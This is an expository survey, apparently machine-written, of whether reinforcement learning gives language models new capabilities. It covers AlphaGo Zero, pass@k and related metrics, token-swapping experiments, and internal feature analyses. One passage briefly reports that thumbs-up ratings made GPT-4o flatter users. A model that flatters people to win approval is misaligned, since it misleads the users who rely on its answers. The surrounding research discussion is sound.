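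Brahe only had to look at Mars and write down where it was. A model that had to predict each entry beforehand would do better if it knew how planets move, and training would strengthen whatever parts of the model improved its predictions. Human understanding therefore sets no upper limit on what a model could learn from human text. A list that gives a large number followed by its two prime factors is also harder to predict than to write, because the writer can start with the primes and multiply them, while a model that reads from left to right has to factor the number.

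The argument shows what very good prediction would require, but not what a given model will learn. Records like Brahe's are a tiny part of all text, so a model can reduce its average error much more by improving on ordinary sentences. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that surpassing humans this way is possible in principle. They mention studies in which models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newton's laws, but also note that newer models have begun to do original mathematics.

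In 2023, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, replied to Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He agreed that models trained to predict human text would become much smarter than humans in the limit. But he asked whether a model's most useful thinking is the work it does to predict what a person would write, or the reasoning it produces by predicting the steps a person would write. If it is mainly the second, the model's skill still depends on human methods.

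A model that predicts people extremely well may still write no better than they do. If it can predict where a person would make a mistake, it will make the same mistake when it continues that person's text. Feedback on sampled answers could then make versions without mistakes more likely. In that case, reinforcement learning would make the model use a skill it had already learned through imitation.

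### AlphaGo Zero

A game of Go has a winner even if no one watching understands the moves. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned only from who won its games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules but no human games, and it started by playing random moves against itself.

For each position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network produced a probability for every move, p, and an estimate of who would win, v. Guided by these, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. This search usually found better moves than the network did by itself. After each game, training adjusted the network to reduce

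(z − v)² − Σ π × log p

Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, and π is the probability the search gave to each move. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large parameters.) The first term improves the network's estimate of who will win, and the second makes its moves more like the search's. A better network makes the next search stronger.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

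| Version | Learned from human games | Result against people | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Won 60–0 online against top professionals in 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | – | 5,185 |

In their blog post *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The program rediscovered common human corner sequences and later preferred variations that people had not known.

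Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within its first 24 hours of training. This result counts against relying on imitation alone, at least in Go. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the original AlphaGo as a student that surpassed its human teachers, but it had also learned from games against itself.

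AlphaGo Zero's training differs from the usual reinforcement learning of language models because a search gave the network a better target than its own choice at nearly every move. GRPO with a verifier only scores complete answers that the model has already written. The search also improved AlphaGo Zero's play. Without it, the network trained for 40 days had a rating of only 3,055. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that a program can surpass people without human examples, but it doesn't show that scoring a language model's answers is enough to do the same.

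### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who helped create AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want to extend this approach to the real world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they distinguish human prejudgment from grounded rewards. An expert who scores a cake recipe after only reading it is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports how it tastes provides a grounded reward, because the score reflects how the cake turned out. Other grounded rewards include exam results, a user's resting heart rate, and the measured strength of a new material.

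Silver and Sutton write that prejudgment usually imposes an "impenetrable ceiling", because a model cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. For example, a rater who scored each of AlphaGo's moves might have marked down its 37th. Silver and Sutton's claim is compatible with the argument that judging an answer is easier than producing one, because a model can still do better than its raters could, but only as far as they can recognize an improvement.

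They want AI systems to act in the world over months or years and keep learning from the results, rather than only be scored on answers to separate questions. The user would set a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network would turn it into a reward based on measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps. If the reward led the system astray, the user's satisfaction would be used to correct it. They see early signs of this shift in AlphaProof, which learned from a proof checker, and in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning.

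Grounded rewards can still teach a model to please people. Silver and Sutton include likes among their possible signals, and the thumbs-up ratings behind GPT-4o's flattering update were also users' reactions to answers they had received.

Sutton has since become more critical of language models. In 2025, he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that they are "about mimicking people", not about figuring out what to do. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he considers large-scale pretraining and language models a "dead end" for superintelligence, and wants systems that keep learning while people use them. He proposes a design called OaK, in which a system sets itself smaller problems and learns from solving them.

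Sutton acknowledged in the lecture that he could not show large-scale examples of OaK, because neural networks still can't reliably keep learning without forgetting or losing the ability to learn. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. His criticism applies best to models that only imitate people. Reinforcement learning with a verifier already lets a model learn from the results of its own attempts, although the learning normally stops before people use the model.

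### How far the example of Go extends

Skeptics reply that Go is an unusually easy place to learn without a teacher. It has exact rules, a program can play millions of cheap games, and the final score is never wrong. Wei lists five properties that make it easier to train an AI system on a task, and his diet example lacks most of what Go offers:

| Property | Go | Finding a healthier diet |
|---|---|---|
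| People agree on what is good | The rules decide who won | People may value weight, heart health and enjoyment differently |
| Checking is fast | Immediate once the game ends | Takes years |
| Many attempts can run at once | Millions of games | Each attempt needs volunteers |
| The score is reliable | Exact | Many other things also affect health |
| The score shows degrees of success | Share of games won | Possible, but hard to measure precisely |

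AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second during its first three days. Running that many trials at one a day would take more than 13,000 years. Self-play also kept the games at the right difficulty, since the opponent was always as strong as the learner. Medicine and business have no automatic source of problems that a beginner solves half the time.

Silver and Sutton accept much of this. They write that earlier systems of this kind did not progress from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. Sutton argues that the world is far too complex for any simulator to capture, so a better simulator may not solve the problem. He concludes that systems must learn in the world itself, but every trial there takes real time and mistakes can do real harm.

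The strongest response to the skeptics is that some valuable work does resemble Go. Wei points to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller ones of equal size. A computer can measure every attempt, and a single better answer is a discovery even if the method doesn't work on other problems. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. His evidence is that AI has solved most AI benchmarks. But as he notes, benchmarks rarely become popular unless they are easy to check, so this record is weak evidence about work that is hard to check.

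Much research combines tasks that can be scored objectively with tasks that people must judge. A program can check a proof or time an algorithm, but people still have to decide whether a theorem is interesting or an explanation is clear. A model can surpass its teachers at the second kind of task only if they can recognize work better than their own.

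## What counts as a new capability

In the specification-writing experiment, the trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model had failed 256 times each. Whether this shows a new capability depends on what "new" means. Someone who thinks training builds skills can say that 256 failures are enough, while someone who thinks it only selects among existing abilities can reply that the starting model needed more attempts.

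### A strict test and a practical one

Under a strict test, a capability is new if the trained model solves a problem that the base model could not solve with unlimited samples. Under a practical test, it is new if the base model would not solve the problem with as many samples as someone could afford.

No finite experiment can show that a model passes the strict test, because the base model might still solve a problem after any number of failures. One correct answer is enough to prove that it can. If n attempts all fail, its chance of success on each attempt is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This bound never reaches zero, but it falls to 2.3% after 128 failures, 0.3% after 1,024 and 0.02% after 16,384.

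It is not useful to call a capability new only if the model previously had no chance of showing it. A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so nothing could ever count as new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even picking tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, one particular solution of 100 tokens would appear about once in 10^518 attempts.

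Sampling software can also make a probability exactly zero. Yue and colleagues used a common setting, top-p of 0.95, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. A solution that needs a token outside this set never appears, however many answers the software draws. But a user can make that solution possible again by changing the setting, so this zero is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

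The practical test gives a definite result, but that result depends on the number of attempts allowed. For example, the AIME24 problems that AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported as newly solved no longer counted as new once Yue and colleagues gave the base model more attempts.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no question with four cases. Training can stabilize behavior that is already likely, amplify behavior that is rare but reachable, or discover behavior that the model's usual way of generating answers would not reach. In the fourth case, the task requires information or tools that the model lacks. The paper counts discovery as creating a capability and attributes it to rewards combined with search, interaction or new information rather than to reinforcement learning alone.

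### Twenty steps

Suppose a solution needs 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. Even with 1,024 attempts, it has about a 0.1% chance of solving the problem. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, its chance of getting all 20 right in one attempt becomes 0.95^20, or about 36%.

| Chance of each step being right | Chance of a complete solution | Pass@1024 |
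|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.004% | 3.7% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 56% |
| 80% | 1.2% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 36% | over 99.9% |

Training only made the model more likely, at each step, to make a choice it already made half the time. Yet the model went from being practically unable to complete the task to completing it routinely. The task therefore counts as a new capability under the practical test but not under the strict one.

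The model could hardly have learned this from the 20-step problem itself, because only about one in 131,000 groups of eight answers would contain a success. It would have to improve its steps on shorter problems. It already solves a problem with two such steps 25% of the time, which gives GRPO plenty to learn from.

The calculation assumes that steps succeed independently and that the model never repairs a mistake. If the model noticed every wrong step and got a second try, its chance of getting each step right would rise from 50% to 75%. It would then complete the solution 0.3% of the time, over 3,000 times as often as without second tries. Learning to check its work could also make a long task achievable.

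### Training on single steps only

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make and test this argument. They call the obstacle the multiplicative barrier. In their example, a model with a 30% chance of getting each of five steps right completes all five 0.24% of the time. Raising the chance for each step to 70% increases this to 17%.

One definition of a new capability uses two thresholds. A problem is in the null set if the model fails all 128 attempts, and in the feasible set if the model succeeds at least 12.5% of the time, or one in eight answers on average. Solving a problem counts as a new capability only if the problem moves from the null set to the feasible set, so one or two lucky answers are not enough.

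The experiment used problems generated from four invented notations for algebra, to keep the model from relying on memorized solutions. One notation is based on the three rotors of an Enigma machine. Each letter stands for a number from 0 to 25, and the model adds the letters in the same position, starting again at A after Z. Combining A,C,Z with B,B,C gives B,D,B. The other notations involve encrypted directions, knitting instructions and moves of a Rubik's cube. The training set had 12,800 problems with a single operation, and the 800 test problems chained two to five operations.

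Wang and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps. After training, 22.6% of the test problems from the null set had moved to the feasible set, where the models' average success rate was about 60%. They also measured success on each operation separately and multiplied the results. The correlation between this product and success on the full problem ranged from 0.69 to 0.96. However, the Llama and Gemma models became less accurate on some single operations that they had handled well before training.

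The null set is a loose standard for "impossible". A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt, as in the paper's example, would solve the problem within 1,024 attempts 92% of the time, so Yue and colleagues would count it as already solvable. The experiment does show that a model that gets better at single steps can learn to solve longer problems routinely without practicing on them.

Better accuracy on single steps does not always carry over to chains of steps. In the string experiment by Yuan and colleagues, practice on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%. If the accuracies simply multiplied, accuracy on pairs should have been about 81%, but it stayed below 25%. The models could carry out the steps but had trouble linking them. Multiplying accuracies works when a model can already chain the steps, as it seems to in repeated algebra. Otherwise, the model must also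 learn to link them.

### Guesses

The practical test relies on pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts reaches the right final answer, even by luck. A model that guesses whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random has a 64% chance of hitting the answer to an AIME problem within 1,024 tries.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, show the problem with a set of probability questions that has only 30 different answers. Given 8,192 attempts per question, the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got every question right at least once. They propose a different measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems for which at least a fraction τ of a model's answers are correct. The two measures are related:

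pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of Cover@τ over all reliability levels τ. At k = 1, all levels count equally. At k = 1,024, 95% of the weight is on levels below 0.3%, where luck matters most.

On a harder version of the probability questions, the base model solved far more problems than its trained versions when many answers were sampled per problem. Its lead in that setting came from counting a problem as solved if any answer was correct, and its score fell sharply once Dragoi and colleagues required just 2.5% of the answers to be correct. Across five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the base model answered 1.1% of problems correctly at least 80% of the time, compared with 12.0% after GRPO training.

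Cover@τ excludes most lucky guesses, but it also excludes real solutions that a model finds once in a thousand attempts. It is already accepted that training makes models more reliable, so a lead at τ = 0.8 does not show that the trained model can do anything new. Lucky guesses are much less of a concern on coding problems.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to the hardest problems, but hundreds of thousands of answers are too many to check by hand. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language model with 8 billion parameters as a judge. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought), counts an answer only if it is correct and the judge accepts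 the reasoning. They ran the judge several times on each solution, compared three rules for combining its verdicts, and inspected some of the hardest cases themselves.

They applied it to DAPO-32B and its base model, one of the pairs in which Yue and colleagues had found the base model ahead at large k. By the new measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Training helped little on MATH-500 and AMC23, which the base model could already solve in a few tries, and not at all on Minerva.

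This result is only as good as the judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 correct solutions and used a program to insert errors. They then recorded how often the original judge and two larger ones accepted each version:

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
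| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer inserted throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

CoT-Pass@K uses the judge only on solutions with correct final answers, so the first two rows matter most. All three judges accepted the damaged reasoning about as often as the original. The larger two mainly rejected solutions whose final answer was wrong, and did so less often if the reasoning repeated the same error.

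A single changed number is a mild error, and a judge that misses one might still catch a badly broken argument. Taşaltı and colleagues found that Qwen3.6 approved 62% of correct answers from the older Qwen2.5 models, which include the base model in the original study, and 95% of those from newer models. Adding the judge lowered pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 points for the newer ones. The judges therefore respond to some difference between models' answers, but the audit gives little reason to think they are checking the mathematics.

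Researchers can run stronger checks when they control the task. In the rewrite grammar and the logic circuits, a program could test whether each step was valid.

### Temperature and answer length

The result of a pass@k test also depends on the sampling temperature. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 answers per question at each of 12 temperatures, and a single answer at temperature 0. Qwen3-4B solved 60.0% of AIME 2025 problems at a temperature of 0.6, and 73.3% at one or more of the temperatures tested.

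More attempts alone did not explain the gain from using several temperatures. With 13,312 answers sampled at a single temperature, about as many as at all the temperatures combined, the model got further answers right, but GPT-5 judged the reasoning behind all of these additional correct answers invalid. Some differences between temperatures may still be luck. The model solved one problem twice in 1,024 attempts at 0.7 and never at 0.9, but if its chance of success were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would still fail every attempt at 0.9 about 14% of the time.

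Wu and colleagues then compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version trained further with reinforcement learning. At a single temperature, the base model never quite matched the trained one. When they combined the base model's samples across temperatures from 0 to 1.4, both models left three problems unsolved, though not the same three. This comparison favored the base model, because the trained model ran at only one temperature. Temperature seems to matter less for some trained models. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), another trained version of Qwen3-4B had a pass@256 between 58% and 61% at three temperatures from 0.4 to 0.8.

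Answer length can matter far more. Researchers usually limit the number of tokens in an answer and count it as wrong if it reaches the limit before giving a result. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised the limit from about 16,000 tokens to 65,000, pass@64 on the 2026 AIME rose from 40.0% to 96.7%.

A limit can also distort the comparison between a base model and its trained version, because base models often write longer answers. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested DeepScaleR-1.5B and its base model on the same 1,000 problems:

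| Token limit | Base model's answers cut off | Trained model's answers cut off | Does the base model overtake at large k? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Apparently, but within the margin of error |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes |

Yang also asked how many published crossovers could be due to chance. Results at neighboring values of k reuse the same answers, so he calculated one margin of error for the whole curve. He accepted a crossover only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one. He tested nine public models, including four from the project that supplied most of Yue and colleagues' mathematics models. Only one met this standard, narrowly, and none did after he corrected for testing several models. There may still have been crossovers that 1,000 problems were too few to confirm.

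On 1,060 new competition problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss within 128 attempts. Yang then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model himself and drew up to 4,096 answers to each of 3,000 problems. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind. Some small models therefore do fall behind their base model when given enough attempts, but this is not a general result of this training.

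### Agents that act over several rounds

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a search engine, and see the results before deciding what to do next. Counting an agent's attempts alone ignores how much it can do in each one. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent may have to search for the film to get the director's name, then search for the director. If it can search only once per attempt, a second attempt starts without the name.

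Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measure PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds when each run has at most T rounds of tool use. They estimate it from recorded runs in the same way as pass@k. With T = 0 the agent has no tools, and the measure is ordinary pass@k. They then define three terms for any given T:

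- The capability boundary is the set of problems that a model has some chance of solving with unlimited runs.
- Capability expansion means that the trained model's boundary contains at least one problem that the base model's does not.
- Efficiency improvement means that both models can solve a problem, but the trained model is more likely to solve it in a single run.

These definitions use the strict test. The experiment used a practical test, in which a problem counted as inside the boundary if a model solved it at least once in 64 runs. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each run would have a 27% chance of failing all 64.

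Zhai and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate expert searches on 200 questions, and another with GRPO on the same 200. They tested each on 100 mathematics problems without tools, 100 comparison questions that need two separate facts, and 100 bridge questions like the one about the director. For each comparison or bridge question, the model had up to five rounds to search ten paragraphs, two of which held the answer.

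| Type of task | Base model | Imitation | GRPO | Solved only after GRPO | Solved only before GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, the base model scored 36% with one run and the GRPO model scored 34%. The GRPO model overtook the base model at about four runs, and its lead was largest at 64. This is the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics and is what one would expect if training had made more problems solvable.

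But the two models differed on only six bridge questions, and if each were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. The difference between the two kinds of training is clearer, since the model trained with GRPO solved nine bridge questions that the model trained by imitation did not, and the reverse happened only once. Bridge questions also depend less on a second search than the example suggests. The base model solved 67 of the 100 at least once when it was limited to a single search per run. Zhai and colleagues tested only one model at one temperature.

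Zhai and colleagues also read the runs for the five bridge questions that only the GRPO model solved. The base model's first search had usually worked, but the model then picked out the wrong name, repeated the first question or wrote a poor second query. The GRPO model's first searches were nearly identical to the base model's, but it copied the right name into the next step. Zhai and colleagues call the result capability expansion and attribute it to a reweighting of strategies that the base model already had.

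## What the improvement consists of

Zhai and colleagues looked for the source of their agent's improvement by reading its runs. Other researchers have analyzed trained models' gains more systematically, by swapping words between a model and its trained version, splitting the gain in score into parts, or comparing what happens inside the two models.

### Borrowing the trained model's words

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* describes a way to combine two models to generate an answer. One was Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained, and the other was the same model after GRPO training. GRPO raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The researchers gave both models the same unfinished answer and compared the tokens they ranked most likely to come next. If these differed, the researchers added the trained model's top token to the answer. Otherwise, the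 base model sampled the next token from its own probabilities, as usual.

The first choices differed at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 times per answer. The hybrid scored 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%).

Under this rule, the hybrid's most likely next token is always the trained model's first choice, because the two models have the same first choice at the other 96% of positions. The hybrid should therefore score about as well as the trained model. The 4% measures only how often the two models' first choices differ, not how much the trained model contributes.

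Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, ran a version without random draws. The hybrid used the base model's first choice where the two models agreed and the trained model's where they differed. The paper reports that the hybrid matched the trained models' accuracy exactly, which was bound to happen because it wrote the same text. The count of disagreements is more informative. In four pairs of models, the first choices differed at 1–4% of positions, and the trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's top five.

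Limiting the number of swaps gives a better test. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba swapped tokens only where the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount. After a fixed number of swaps, the original model wrote the rest alone. The base model was Qwen2.5-32B, also straight from pretraining, and the problems came from AIME 2024.

| Trained version | Swaps into the base model's answers | Base model's accuracy | Swaps into the trained model's answers | Trained model's accuracy |
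|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | 38 per answer | 8% → over 25% | 29 per answer | 26% → about 8% |
| DAPO | 280 per answer | 8% → over 44% | 173 per answer | 45% → about 8% |

Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, starting with the first few. Changing a few words can therefore make an answer better or worse, although the stronger trained model needed many more swaps. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that replacing a small share of tokens raises base models to the accuracy of their trained versions.

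### What the borrowed words do

All 1,920 of the hybrid's answers in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. In most cases this replaced "To" or "Assistant". The second is a label from the chat format, so the base model was often continuing the template instead of starting its answer. The researchers tested how much the opening mattered by itself:

| How the answers were written | Pass@1 | Share of the gain recovered |
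|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | – |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice wherever the two disagreed | 14.7% | 51% |
| Hybrid | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

A user could get about a third of the gain by typing one word. The later words borrowed from the trained model added another 5.2 points, and most of that depended on using that model's choices, not just on sampling less randomly.

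Most of the borrowed words look unimportant. In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the replacements changed ordinary wording. Only about 2% introduced an opening or a pause such as "Wait", but these could matter a lot. One problem was to count the pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. In one answer, the hybrid added these to get 118. The base model's first choice was then to start a new heading, but the trained model's was "Wait". After that word, the base model wrote most of a check for overlap, which showed that (0, 0) was in both families and led to the correct answer, 117.

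Writing "Wait" helps only at the right moment. The trained model wrote it 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But when the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" whenever it started a heading after a formula, its accuracy fell to 4.5%.

Power sampling, which Karan and Du had found about as accurate as reinforcement learning, recovered none of the gain on AIME. On the easier MATH-500 problems, it recovered 18–27% of the gain for three base models. The length of the AIME answers seems to have been a problem, since the share with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. The test used one setting and a limit of 8,192 tokens, so other settings might do better. The result still weakens the argument that training only makes a model's likely answers more likely, at least on hard problems.

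With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Variety is a likely reason, since among 16 answers to the same problem, the trained model used an average of 3.2 different openings, the hybrid 9.7 and the base model 15.6. Taking 8% of the answers from the base model and the rest from the trained one gave only 61.5%, so the gain depended on mixing the models within each answer.

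The improvement in a model's choices can therefore be separated from the loss of variety that hurts trained models at large k. The result doesn't show that training made new problems solvable. The hybrid is a third system that runs both models for every token, and its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

The hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's, and length affects scores whenever answers have a token limit. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, therefore splits a trained model's gain in pass@1 into three parts:

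- Finishing is the gain from completing more answers within the limit.
- Reliability is the gain from getting more of the completed answers right.
- Reach is the trained model's score on problems that the base model completed eight times and always got wrong, minus the base model's score in the reverse case.

Without reach, pass@1 is the share of answers completed times the share of those that are right, and a change in it splits as follows:

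finishing = change in share completed × trained model's accuracy on completed answers

reliability = base model's share completed × change in accuracy on completed answers

Suppose the base model completes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. The trained model completes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. Of the 24-point gain, 18 points come from completing more answers (the 30-point rise in completion times the trained model's 60% accuracy). The other 6 come from getting more of the completed answers right (the 10-point rise in accuracy times the base model's 60% completion rate).

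As an example of reach, suppose a test has 300 problems. The trained model solves four of them half the time, while the base model fails all eight attempts at each. On two other problems, the base model succeeds half the time and the trained model fails all eight attempts. Reach is then (4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5) / 300, or about 0.3 percentage points.

Yang compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they were trained from. All 20 had been trained on mathematics, and the tests covered mathematics and physics. When answers were limited to about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in whether models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the changes in score, counting losses as well as gains.

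Giving the base models more tokens removed much of the difference. On problems where the trained models had finished more often and scored higher at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models averaged 68% and the base models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the base models reached 80%. On problems chosen the same way at 8,000 tokens, the base models rose from 38% to 59%, still below the trained models' 65%.

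ProRL v2, which NVIDIA trained for more than 3,000 steps, is an extreme case. When answers were limited to about 8,000 tokens, as in training, the starting model finished 45% of its physics answers and the trained model finished 99%. The trained model scored 17.8 points higher, entirely because it finished more answers.

For 16 of the 20 models, the base model already completed at least 93% of its physics answers within the limit used in training. Reliability rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 points, while finishing more answers added only 0.2. To test whether the trained models used steps that their base models couldn't produce, Yang had language models compare right and wrong answers to 40 problems that the base models solved only sometimes. The comparison found 26 steps that decided whether an answer was right, and all 26 appeared in the base models' answers. In 17 cases, a wrong answer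 from the base model stated the step but didn't carry it through.

Reach was at most 2.1 points on each of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and confirmed only five. In most of the others, the base model solved the problem when given more attempts. Two of the five confirmed cases came from ProRL v2.

These results probably understate what reinforcement learning can add. The 20 models started from seven base models, all of which could already write long reasoning. Four of the seven had learned it by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. Reach also subtracts the problems a model loses from those it gains, so a model that learns to solve ten problems but can no longer solve ten others scores about zero.

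Eight attempts are few, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails all eight 43% of the time. The definition also leaves out any problem on which the base model left any of its eight answers unfinished. Among these excluded problems, those the base model never got right accounted for about a tenth of the gain where it usually finished its answers, and a third where it often ran out of tokens. Counting them as unsolved would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points.

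### Format and reasoning inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for changes inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For example, one feature might be active at the start of a new step and another at units of measurement. They built a single dictionary of 12,288 features for the base model and its later versions, so they could follow the same feature through training.

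Over 600 steps of GRPO, only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger were mostly active at arithmetic symbols, formula markers and breaks between steps, while those that grew weaker related more to the content of the problem and the text linking its steps.

The reward required a correct answer in a particular format. Du and colleagues therefore also counted correct answers in any format:

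| | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | In the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Base model with the strengthened features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Most of the apparent gain came from putting answers where the grader could find them. In the last row, the researchers added the strengthened features directly to the model's internal activity without training it, which had much the same effect. The test was small, and the differences in the middle column are within its margin of error.

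Worked examples in the prompt can also produce some of the improvement that training does. In another comparison, they raised a base model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% that the trained model reached without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%.

Du and colleagues then took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts. This fits the selection view, but the base model already got these problems right 23.5% of the time on average, so they were not far beyond its ability.

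Longer training improved reasoning as well as format. After another 2,000 steps, the instruction-tuned model scored 40.8%, counting correct answers in any format, compared with 30.0% for the base model in that test. The format changes came early, with about 86% of the strengthening of features complete after 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. The higher score doesn't show whether the base model could have found the same answers with more attempts.

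The researchers also identified features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%. Although adding features to the base model was enough to produce the format, adding these arithmetic features raised accuracy by only about 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. These features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the base model.

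In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested whether training improves a model's internal sense of when reasoning has gone wrong. They planted mistakes in solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the internal activity of OLMo-2-1B at 13 points in its training. Given one flawed and one sound example, the classifiers picked out the flawed one about 80–84% of the time, with no clear improvement over training. But the model's pass@1 on GSM8K rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement in accuracy to explain.

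### Few weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only 5–30% of a model's weights, across seven training algorithms and ten models. When they trained only those weights and froze the rest, they got nearly the same model.

Imitation changes a model far more than reinforcement learning does. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that imitation left only about 5–15% of weights unchanged, compared with 70–95% for reinforcement learning. *Sparse but Critical* finds that imitation also shifts the probabilities of the models' words at many more positions. One would expect a smaller change when a model learns from its own answers, which were already fairly likely, than when it learns from someone else's.

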